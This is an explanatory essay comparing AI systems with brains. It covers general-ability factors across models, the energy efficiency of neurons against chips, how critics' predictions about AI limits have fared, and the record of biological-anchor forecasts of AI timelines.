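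Neither world implies that AI will stay below the human level. Even in the contingent world, models can keep getting better at nearly everything for as long as developers can pay for the data and computing. The difference matters more for cost and for tasks that nobody has trained models to do. In the deep world, progress on programming would also improve a model's judgement about, say, a rare disease, while in the contingent world someone would have to work on rare diseases specifically.

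### Strange intelligence and a shared scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that minds can be compared, but not on a single scale of intelligence. In their view, a mind is more general if it can use information to reach more kinds of goals in more kinds of surroundings. A person, for example, is clearly more general than a chess program. But they reject a single score for generality for the same reason they reject a single scale of intelligence.

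They don't think the human g factor provides such a score, because the link between IQ-test puzzles and wider abilities may hold only in people. They also expect people to keep some advantages over machines, so they think a superintelligence that beats us at almost everything is less likely than a system with both superhuman strengths and odd weaknesses.

AI systems can have a strong general factor and still have very uneven abilities by human standards. The high correlations among benchmarks show only that the same models tend to come out ahead on different tests. Suppose every model is excellent at recalling facts and terrible at remembering last week's conversation, and the best model is slightly better than the others at both. The two abilities will correlate strongly, even though every model is far better at the first than the second.

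This doesn't support their doubts about superintelligence, though, because even the weakest abilities of an uneven system could be better than ours. Their prediction depends on machines remaining worse than us at some things, and we can't infer that from correlations.

Some researchers hope to put people and models on a shared scale, but giving both the same tests isn't enough. *General intelligence disentangled* explains that the usual statistical methods estimate ability relative to a particular population. On a scale based on people's results, for instance, repeating a 50-digit number would count as extremely difficult, so a simple program that could do it would seem brilliant. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* suggests instead describing the dimensions along which minds vary, so that animals and machines can be placed in different parts of the same space.

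### Tests that could separate the explanations

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark for something unusual that models haven't seen in training, then checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. A strong correlation would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. People also pay most attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which could make the correlation look weaker than it is.

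Another approach is to compare models of the same size, age and training cost. If the general factor disappeared, that would suggest it came mostly from differences in scale and date. The comparison would also test Hoel's principle that improving a system for one purpose makes it worse for others. If the principle holds, the models that are strongest at some tasks should be weakest at others. The "Claudiness" component roughly fits this pattern, but it could be the result of Anthropic's choice of what to work on rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

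An experiment like the one on working memory in mice would be more convincing. A developer could make several copies of a model, train each on a different skill with the same amount of computing, and test them all on skills none of them had practised. If most kinds of training raised all the scores, the model would have something like a general ability. If each copy improved only at its own skill and closely related ones, the contingent explanation would be better. Developers can run this experiment far more easily than biologists, because they can start with identical copies and control everything each copy learns.

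## Do the limits on brains apply to machines?

Limits set by physics apply to every machine, but a machine can escape limits that come from living cells or from being part of an animal. A brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull, and nobody can copy a trained brain the way developers copy a trained model. Some writers argue that brains do so much on so little power that engineers have little room to do better. Their argument depends on whether the brain's limits come from physics or from biology.

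### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information always uses energy. A bit of memory can be in two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whichever state it was in, which halves the number of states the memory could be in. The second law of thermodynamics allows this only if the number of possible states rises somewhere else, so the memory has to give off heat. The least possible amount is the Landauer limit:

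energy per bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

*k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A watt is one joule per second, so a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Brains seem to use far more energy for each signal than the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. *Energetics of the brain and AI* describes a calculation by Karlheinz Meier in which 10¹¹ spikes a second use 10⁻¹⁰ joules each and 10¹⁵ synaptic signals a second use 10⁻¹⁴ joules each. That is 10 watts for the spikes and 10 for the synaptic signals. On these figures, one synaptic signal uses about three million times the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel says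 he thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near that limit. He notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

However, a synaptic signal may do more useful work than the erasure of one bit, so the size of the gap depends on what counts as computation.

### An energy audit of the cortex

*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) distinguishes communication from computation. Communication moves information without changing it, as the optic nerve does, while computation turns inputs into a different output. The paper comments on Levy and Calvert's energy audit of the human cortex, which treats each neuron as a device that estimates something from its inputs and encodes the result in the timing of its spikes.

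Levy and Calvert found that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and about 3.5 watts for communication. The rest of the brain's power goes to other regions, to keeping cells alive, and to heat lost when cells turn glucose into usable fuel.

Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation, as they define it, takes about 10⁸ times as much energy as the physical ideal. They also find that neurons are well tuned in how many synaptic signals they collect before firing. These findings are compatible because the first compares a neuron with an ideal device that no cell could build, while the second takes the energy real cells use as given. A neuron that collects too few signals makes a poor estimate, but each extra signal uses energy and adds less information than the one before. Levy and Calvert calculated the best number in two ways and got about 2,000 and 2,500.

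How far a neuron's energy use exceeds the Landauer limit depends on what counts as computation. In *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) calculated that resetting a neuron after a spike takes more than ten million times the limit for each bit it sends. Including inhibitory signals, which make a neuron less likely to fire, raised the figure to more than a billion times the limit. They then reclassified 99.998% of the energy as communication within the neuron, leaving only the final step that triggers a spike. They predicted that part of this step takes place close to the limit.

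### Cannell's case that brains are near a practical limit

In his blog post *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues in detail that engineers can't do much better than the brain on the same power. He first argues that the Landauer limit is too low to be useful, because at that energy heat would make a switch wrong half the time. A switch that is wrong 1% of the time needs about five times as much energy, and one reliable enough for a computer chip needs about 50 times as much.

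He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that each tile uses this energy every time it passes on a bit. On that basis, he estimates that the brain's wiring needs up to about one watt.

Cannell's estimate for synapses assumes that each signal is equivalent to multiplying two numbers with about eight bits of precision, which means distinguishing 256 levels. An analogue device represents a number by the size of a current, and the current fluctuates because it consists of separate charged particles. With *N* particles, the typical fluctuation is about 1/√*N* of the total. With about 100,000 particles, it is one part in 300, roughly the precision required. He calculates that the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt to signal at this precision.

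He puts the brain's actual power use at ten watts, so he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its kind and size. Running the brain's network a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, and running it a million times faster would take 10 megawatts. On a fixed ten watts, an animal can have a small, fast network or a large, slow one. He thinks the brain is slow for a good reason, arguing that the large network is more useful because it can remember more.

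### What Cannell's critics dispute

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that thermodynamics doesn't require most of this energy use. A reliable bit needs a lot of energy to hold its state, but physics allows a machine to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A machine can also multiply digitally, and the physical minimum energy for multiplying two eight-bit numbers that way is about 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure for a synapse. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive could drift through space forever without using any.

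Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and he agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. He doubts that the alternative, reversible computing, will be practical at room temperature. The physicist David Wolpert is also sceptical, and says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that physicists in his field see it as a non-starter. They may well be right, but Cannell's limit is still a forecast about engineering, not a law of physics.

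Even ordinary wires might be able to lose less energy. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains that chips use about 500 millivolts in their wires because transistors need that much to switch reliably. A wire alone could carry a reliable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Energy loss rises with the square of the voltage, so today's wires lose roughly 500,000 times as much energy as they need to. To avoid this, engineers would have to put billions of tiny voltage converters on a chip or invent a different switch. Byrnes thinks this is possible in principle but very hard, and he doesn't expect it soon.

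The most important objection is that modelling a synapse and doing a synapse's job are different tasks, as Carlsmith's hurricane example suggests. A commenter makes this point against Cannell in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 discussion thread. Even if an eight-bit multiplication is a good model of a synapse, thinking may not require eight-bit multiplications.

Cannell replied that a synapse does more than pass on a bit. It stores a connection strength, combines it with incoming signals and adjusts it during learning, and artificial networks also need about eight bits of precision to learn well. This is good evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs 10¹⁴ or more synaptic operations per second, because a different method might need far fewer.

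Brains are inefficient at arithmetic. A person's brain uses about 1,200 joules in the minute it might take to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator does it almost instantly with a tiny fraction of that energy. Cannell accepts that brains are probably inefficient at such tasks, and limits his claim that they are efficient to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. But many of the tasks people want AI to do, such as proving theorems and writing software, are also recent in evolutionary terms. Even if the brain runs a brain-like network very efficiently, it may be an inefficient way to do much of the work people now use it for.

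### Energy, speed and cost

Cannell's figures show how differently brains and chips use their power.

| | Human brain | One graphics chip of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | about 300 watts |
| Fastest signalling rate | about 1,000 spikes a second | about 10⁹ cycles a second |
| Signal speed | up to 100 metres a second | about half the speed of light |
| Memory | about 10¹⁵ bits | less than a thousandth of that |
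| Adding capacity | limited by the skull | connect more chips |
| Copying what it has learned | no known method | copy a file |

A chip has to use its speed to simulate many connections in turn, so it doesn't think a million times faster than a person. Cannell calculates that storing a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 of these chips, which together could run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

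Whether a machine or a brain uses less energy depends on the task. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person would need ten minutes to write the same answer, the machine uses about one-fourteenth as much energy as the person's brain. If the person could answer in five seconds, the machine uses almost nine times as much. Long tasks that need many rounds of reasoning use much more energy than a typical request.

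Training uses far more energy. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* puts the energy used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about five megawatt-hours in 30 years, so the training took as much energy as about 190 brains use in that time. But a model trained once can serve millions of people, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

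*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, but if the seller covers its electricity bill at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, each answer can use at most four watt-hours, the amount a brain uses in 12 minutes.

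For many jobs, energy efficiency hardly matters. Another commenter in the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* thread imagines a machine that does a person's work using 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times the power of a brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in many countries. Cannell agreed that the supply of chips was a tighter constraint. He added that energy matters more for robots, and that all the power the world generates would run only about 250 million of these 20-kilowatt machines.

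People are also slow to act on what they think. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries about one bit. By the same measure, a language model that writes 50 words a second produces about 250 bits a second.

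Zheng and Meister contrast this rate with the roughly 10⁹ bits a second that the senses take in. They suggest that people follow one train of thought at a time because early nervous systems evolved to steer an animal through its surroundings. The slower rate measures output, so it doesn't show how much computing the brain does or how good its ideas are. But it does limit how fast a person can write, speak or give instructions, and there is no reason to expect machines to have the same limit.

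### Which limits bind a data centre

Physics limits data centres as well as brains. Both have to get rid of heat, neither can send signals faster than light, and conventional computers need a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit, to erase each bit. Today's chips use far more than that minimum. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* that adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules), roughly 200,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing 32 bits. Chips may be much closer to the practical limit. Cannell estimates that the chips of 2021 used only 10 to 100 times as much energy as the best possible chips of the same general design.

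Other limits come from cells. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculates that one spike in the human cortex uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the fuel that powers cells. About half of this energy powers the spike's effects at the synapses that receive it, and a third is used to send it along the axon. The cortex's normal energy supply allows only about one neuron in 312 to send a strong signal at any moment. The low speed of signals in axons and Hofman's maximum brain size also depend on the properties of cells, so none of these figures applies to a chip.

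The remaining limits, such as the size of the birth canal, the length of childhood and the food an animal can find, come from being an animal. Infants spend nearly half their energy on their brains, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). These limits don't apply to data centres. The supercomputer Frontier uses 21 megawatts, as much power as a million brains.

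But machines also use a lot of energy to move data. Wu and colleagues report that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Cannell calculates that a conventional chip running a brain-sized network at 100 steps a second would use about 300 kilowatts just to move connection strengths from memory to the processor. The brain avoids this by storing each strength in the synapse that uses it. Data centres use less energy per request by fetching each strength once and using it for many people's requests. This works because every copy of a model has the same strengths.

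Long texts cause a similar problem. *Beyond scaling* (2026) compares the wiring of large brains with transformers, which in their basic form compare every chunk of text with every other. A text twice as long then needs four times as many comparisons. Engineers have left out most of the long-distance connections, much as evolution did in large brains. They may have more to learn from brains. Wu and colleagues gave the units of an image-recognition network several branches each, like a neuron's dendrites. The network needed only a quarter as many units to reach similar accuracy with the same total number of connections, so it sent fewer signals between layers.

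*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argues that a superintelligence would need far more energy than civilisation can supply, at least with present-day chips. The Frontier supercomputer performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. At that efficiency, Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take about 12 kilowatts, and a system with a thousand times as much computing power would take about 12 megawatts, little more than half of what Frontier uses. If matching a brain instead took 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is very probably more than enough, one brain would require 12 gigawatts, the output of about a dozen large power stations. The argument therefore holds only if the brain's computation is near the top of his range or a superintelligence needs many thousands of times as much computing power as a brain.

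## What happened to predictions that brain-unlike AI would fall short

Between 2019 and 2025, some critics who cite brains or organisms named specific things that they said AI systems could not do or would never do. Most of those claims can now be checked.

### Problem solving, common sense and transfer

Stone (2024) wrote in *AI versus the human brain*, published in the Royal Society of Biology's magazine, that predicting the next word "cannot provide the problem-solving abilities demanded of an AGI". His examples were fair at the time. ChatGPT couldn't play checkers. It also said that Bell's theorem, a result in quantum physics, could be false, correctly defined a theorem as something proved true, and then repeated the mistake.

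The claim has failed for planning and for problems that take many steps, since models now finish day-long software tasks. The mathematician Pavel Etingof and the historian Slava Gerovitch report in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that a model can produce a decent, and sometimes excellent, mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help.

In January 2022, Roli and colleagues made a narrower claim, that a planning program can find a new use for an object only if the use follows from facts and rules already in the program. Three months later, Google researchers released SayCan, which used a language model to plan for a robot. As Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the model could break cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, and it had enough general knowledge to reject a placemat as a substitute. The model had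 learned this from text, so nobody had to write a rule about placemats.

Common sense is harder to judge. Roli and colleagues listed it among the abilities that AI lacked, but they also wrote that it probably has no general definition and that it is unclear what it would mean for a computer to have it. That made their claim too vague to test. Their one concrete example of the flexible thinking they meant was a puzzle whose sums make sense only to someone who counts the closed loops in the printed digits. The puzzle is a poor test now because their paper explains the answer and is free to read online.

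The claim about transfer was clearer. In 2022, Roli and colleagues described AI's successes as confined to narrow domains, and noted that a program that plans tasks can't usually recognise faces. That was a reasonable description of most systems at the time, but it is wrong about today's leading ones. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models rank first and second in the company's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed only for robots. This also counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that specialists would beat generalists, although the generalists are slow and expensive to run.

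Transfer can also mean coping with a task unlike anything in training, which outsiders can't check without seeing the training data.

### Mathematical insight

Roli and colleagues chose mathematics as a hard case for their argument because it seems the easiest human activity to reduce to rules. They accept that a finished proof is a chain of deductions, but say that finding one is different. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s and compared the work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. In their view, each move to a new room takes an insight, and "the insight itself is not algorithmic".

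Since then, AI systems have found many proofs. In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 50 years. The conjecture is that any network that can't be split by cutting one link has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Howlett (2026) reports that the prompt included an instruction not to give up, and that the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon was surprised at how short the proof was.

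In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) reports that Alpöge announced the proof in four pages and released a formal version of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

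The results in optimisation concern paths along the edges of flat-sided shapes. On a cube, the shortest path from one corner to the opposite one has three edges, which is the number of faces (six) minus the number of dimensions (three). In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that faces minus dimensions is always enough to get between any two corners of any flat-sided shape, in any number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the number of edges needed grows no faster than some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions.

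An OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026. Huiberts notes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that specialists had been divided about the answer and that most would not have bet either way. The same batch of papers included a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets every nutritional requirement. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data, as it could with the older efficient methods.

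Blind search could not have produced these results, though Roli and colleagues might reply that the machines merely searched. Ten thousand agents each trying a million moves a second for 88 hours would have made about 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts. A proof of only 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each, has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and real proofs are far longer. The shapes that disprove the Hirsch conjecture are also too large for any computer to build one by one, since the smallest has something like 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to the AI system that Huiberts asked.

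Something running on ordinary computers must have directed the agents towards promising ideas. The 2022 claim has failed if "insight" means whatever lets a mathematician find the next step in a proof. If it means a conscious experience or a special grasp of meaning, no proof could test the claim, and machines evidently don't need insight to solve the problems.

### People chose the problems

The critics' best remaining reply is that the machines solved problems that people had posed. Jaeger argued in 2023 that algorithms can't set their own goals, and the mathematical results don't contradict him. The Clay Mathematics Institute put the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis on its list of prize problems in 2000. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, points out that OpenAI's papers of 24 November settled both problems he had set for large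 online collaborations of mathematicians, the Hirsch problem in 2010 and another in 2015. It is also unclear how much help the machines had. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked its model to do on the Hirsch problem or how far people steered it.

Mathematicians now emphasize choosing their goals. Terence Tao, one of the most eminent, calls problem solving "only a proxy" for the field's deeper goals in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026). In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it.

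This is a good point about mathematics, but accepting it means giving up most of what Roli and colleagues said about the subject. Their example was Wiles, who was working on a problem that Fermat had posed in the seventeenth century. If solving someone else's problem doesn't require insight, Wiles was a poor example. Choosing good problems may still be beyond AI. Researchers could test this by asking models to propose conjectures and checking some years later which ones mathematicians found fruitful. But Braverman's question is also partly about who should decide what mathematics is for, and people could reasonably want to keep that decision even if a machine were better at picking problems.

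Another possible reply is that the machines relied on human ideas. Awan (2026) raises this about the Navier–Stokes proof in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, and Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* covers a bitter dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI began using the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence of machine insight, though human mathematicians also build on others' work. The dispute doesn't affect the Hirsch or cycle double cover results.

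A proof may also teach people very little. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution two weeks after its release. This matters to anyone who values mathematics for understanding. But the complaint is about how well the system explains a result, whereas Roli and colleagues had said that an algorithm could not find one.

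### Why mathematics came first

Tao says mathematics suited AI so well because anyone can check a proof objectively, all the work can be done on a computer, and there is a huge amount of good written material to learn from. He calls AI's abilities "extremely jagged" and says it does much worse where judgement is subjective, data are scarce or the task depends on the physical world. Even in mathematics, he adds, most problems at the frontier remain unsolved despite massive amounts of computing.

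His first reason also helps explain why another prediction went wrong. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, calculated that a language model's creativity is "capped at the level of an average human" and can't reach expert standards under current design principles. According to Landymore's summary in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, Cropley reasons that a system working by probability must eventually produce either unoriginal output or nonsense.

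A system that can check its work doesn't have to succeed on its first attempt. If one attempt in a thousand is both new and correct, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success, and a proof checker will find it. Cropley's cap has therefore failed for mathematics. It may still hold for novels, because no program can reliably pick out the one good draft in a thousand.

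### Learning from few examples

Zador argued in 2019 that artificial networks need far more examples than animals do. He is still right about the main stage of training. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, allows at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has encountered by age 13. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion chunks of text, or roughly 25 trillion words, which is about 250,000 times the BabyLM limit.

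Children also get data of other kinds. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in 10⁹ bits a second. At that rate, a child awake for 14 hours a day takes in about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ bits by age 13. Qwen3's training text comes to about 10¹⁵ bits, so by this measure the child has had some 200 times more data than the model. But much of the child's data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't explain most of the gap.

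Evolution also gives children a head start, but it can't have given them the equivalent of a language model's training text. The whole human genome would fit in 750 megabytes, while Qwen3's training text would fill well over 100 million megabytes. Children must mainly inherit a better way of learning, and nobody has yet worked out how to build it into a machine.

A model learns much faster once it has finished its training. Williams describes an OpenAI employee who gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. By the fifth attempt, its painting was very good. A specialised robot system may still need someone to guide it through a task hundreds of times, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Zador's complaint has held for training from scratch but failed, at least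 in some cases, for learning a new task afterwards. This pattern fits his account of animals fairly well, because he compared training to evolution.

### Continual learning

Hawkins wrote in 2021 that an intelligent machine has to learn continuously, as brains do. Today's models mostly don't, because their connection strengths stay fixed while they work. Whatever a model learns during a task is lost afterward unless the model writes it down.

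A robot test shows how developers work around this. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model gets five practice runs at a task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes, starting each one afresh from a copy of those files. A person who could no longer form memories might manage in a similar way with a notebook. The model's files have one advantage over a notebook, because code can store a movement exactly. But a model can't record what it can't express in words or code, and it has to find and read the right note every time.

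Developers also replace models often; GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two months. This keeps a company's product up to date, but no single model gets better at a job over years, as an employee does. Hawkins's description is still accurate on this point. His further claim, that a machine can't be intelligent without continuous learning, depends on whether notes and replacement models can adequately substitute for it.

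### Acting in the physical world

The prediction that AI would struggle to control bodies has held up best, though by a shrinking margin. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and that they could not control a humanoid at all without a pretrained controller.

Artificial Analysis ran its test in November, giving each model a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The best model succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. The models did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

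Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks for two-armed robots, with 30 trials of each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 previous attempts. It also did better at pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach, a task that resembles the cloth-pulling problems psychologists give apes and infants. The task requires the robot to see a towel as a tool, which is the kind of affordance Roli and colleagues had in mind.

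Playground tracks five older robot benchmarks. The best system could do 17% of their tasks at least four times out of five in August 2025, 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. Most of the gain came in the last three months, which is a short time from which to project a trend, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra also had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, and that it is far too large to run on board a robot. A crow or a mouse does better with a tiny fraction of the power. The critics' prediction has held so far, but none of them said how long it would hold, so nobody can say when it would count as wrong.

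### Whether AI became more like a brain

The systems that did these things differ somewhat from the ones the critics had in mind. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so the models also learn by trying things. They can take in images, write notes, run programs and see the results. An essay in Big Think argued that AGI won't arise in systems that only receive data passively, because learning about causes requires interfering with the world and watching what changes. A model that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message is making a change and observing its effect, at least inside a computer.

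This partly vindicates the critics who said something was missing. It seems to support Fedorenko and her colleagues in particular, because developers went on to add specialised training and separate modules much like those the group suggested in 2024. Riley's claim that language models could only ever rearrange what people had already written seems to have held up much less well.

These systems still resemble brains only loosely. Rewards, notes and tools don't copy cortical columns or the innate circuits of animals, and the core of each system is still a transformer. Some differences that critics thought important have also mattered little for performance. Stone objected in 2024 that a language model has no activity of its own between conversations, when it has "more in common with a brick" than with a brain. That is still largely true, but it didn't stop these systems from producing the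 proofs.

A developer could measure how much the additions contributed by training a model of the same size on text alone and testing it on the same mathematics. If that model could do nearly all of the mathematics, the critics would have been wrong about prediction too.

None of this supports the argument that only organisms can be general agents, because every addition runs on an ordinary computer and none makes the system maintain itself.

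### How AI researchers did

Others shared the biologists' doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. Most respondents (76%) said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

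It isn't yet clear whether the respondents were right, because developers have changed their methods as well as scaling them up, and people still disagree about whether AGI exists. The respondents were also more careful than some of the biologists, calling the outcome "unlikely" rather than "impossible".

AI researchers have often been too optimistic. Stone quotes Claude Shannon, a founder of the field, who in 1961 confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 to 15 years. Specialists have also been too pessimistic about progress that was only months away. The designer of the humanoid test in Scientific American set tasks that he thought would need a sense of touch, such as putting a key in a lock, and admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on cameras alone. In June 2026, the same magazine ran *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s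 hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) under a line saying that new results challenged AI's promise on the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI published its proof three months later.

Lists of failed predictions are biased because people remember the spectacular failures. A critic who wrote in 2021 that robots would still be bad at laundry in 2026 was right, but hardly anyone would quote the remark. Sharp claims are also easier to refute than vague ones, so Stone and Cropley look worse than writers who said only that AI lacks true understanding. Reports of AI's successes are also biased, because companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom the ones on which they spent heavily and failed. This is why Tao warns that press releases give a misleading picture of how much of mathematics remains unsolved.

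## How AI forecasts built on biological estimates have fared

Some forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI will match people. In 1988 Moravec expected this to happen by about 2010, when he thought computers would be as fast as the brain. In 1999 he moved his date to 2040. Computers reached the speed he predicted roughly on time, but AI did not match people by 2010. Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

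Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a brain-like system, but not the computing needed to train one. The best-known attempt to correct this is the model in Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, which is also the source of the evolution anchor.

### From anchors to a date

The model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford it. Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra used six biological anchors as guesses:

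- The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP before any allowance for machines that learn less efficiently.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a network roughly as powerful as a brain and estimate the cost of training it. They differ in how long each training example lasts.
- The genome and evolution anchors are her estimates from the size of the human genome and from the computation in all animal brains.

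The neural-network anchors multiply three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP/s of the network × seconds per example × number of examples

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives the model's figures as about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 10¹³ rounds of training. If each round needs only one second of experience to measure how well the network did, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP. If each round needs an hour, training takes 3,600 times as much, and if it needs a year, about 30 million times as much.

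Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the six anchors, as Epoch AI explains, and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

Next she projected effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. It grows when developers spend more, chips get cheaper, or better algorithms get the same result from less computing. For each future year, the model adds up the probability of every requirement that a developer could meet by then, which gives the chance that transformative AI is affordable. That chance was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

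### The error in the growth rate

In his February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and he concludes that Cotra's median was about 20 years too late. This compares her forecast with what other forecasters now expect, because the event itself, a tenfold speedup of the world economy, hasn't happened yet.

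The review traces most of the error to effective compute. Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. At a constant rate, the time needed to close a gap is:

years = orders of magnitude to cover / log₁₀(growth per year)

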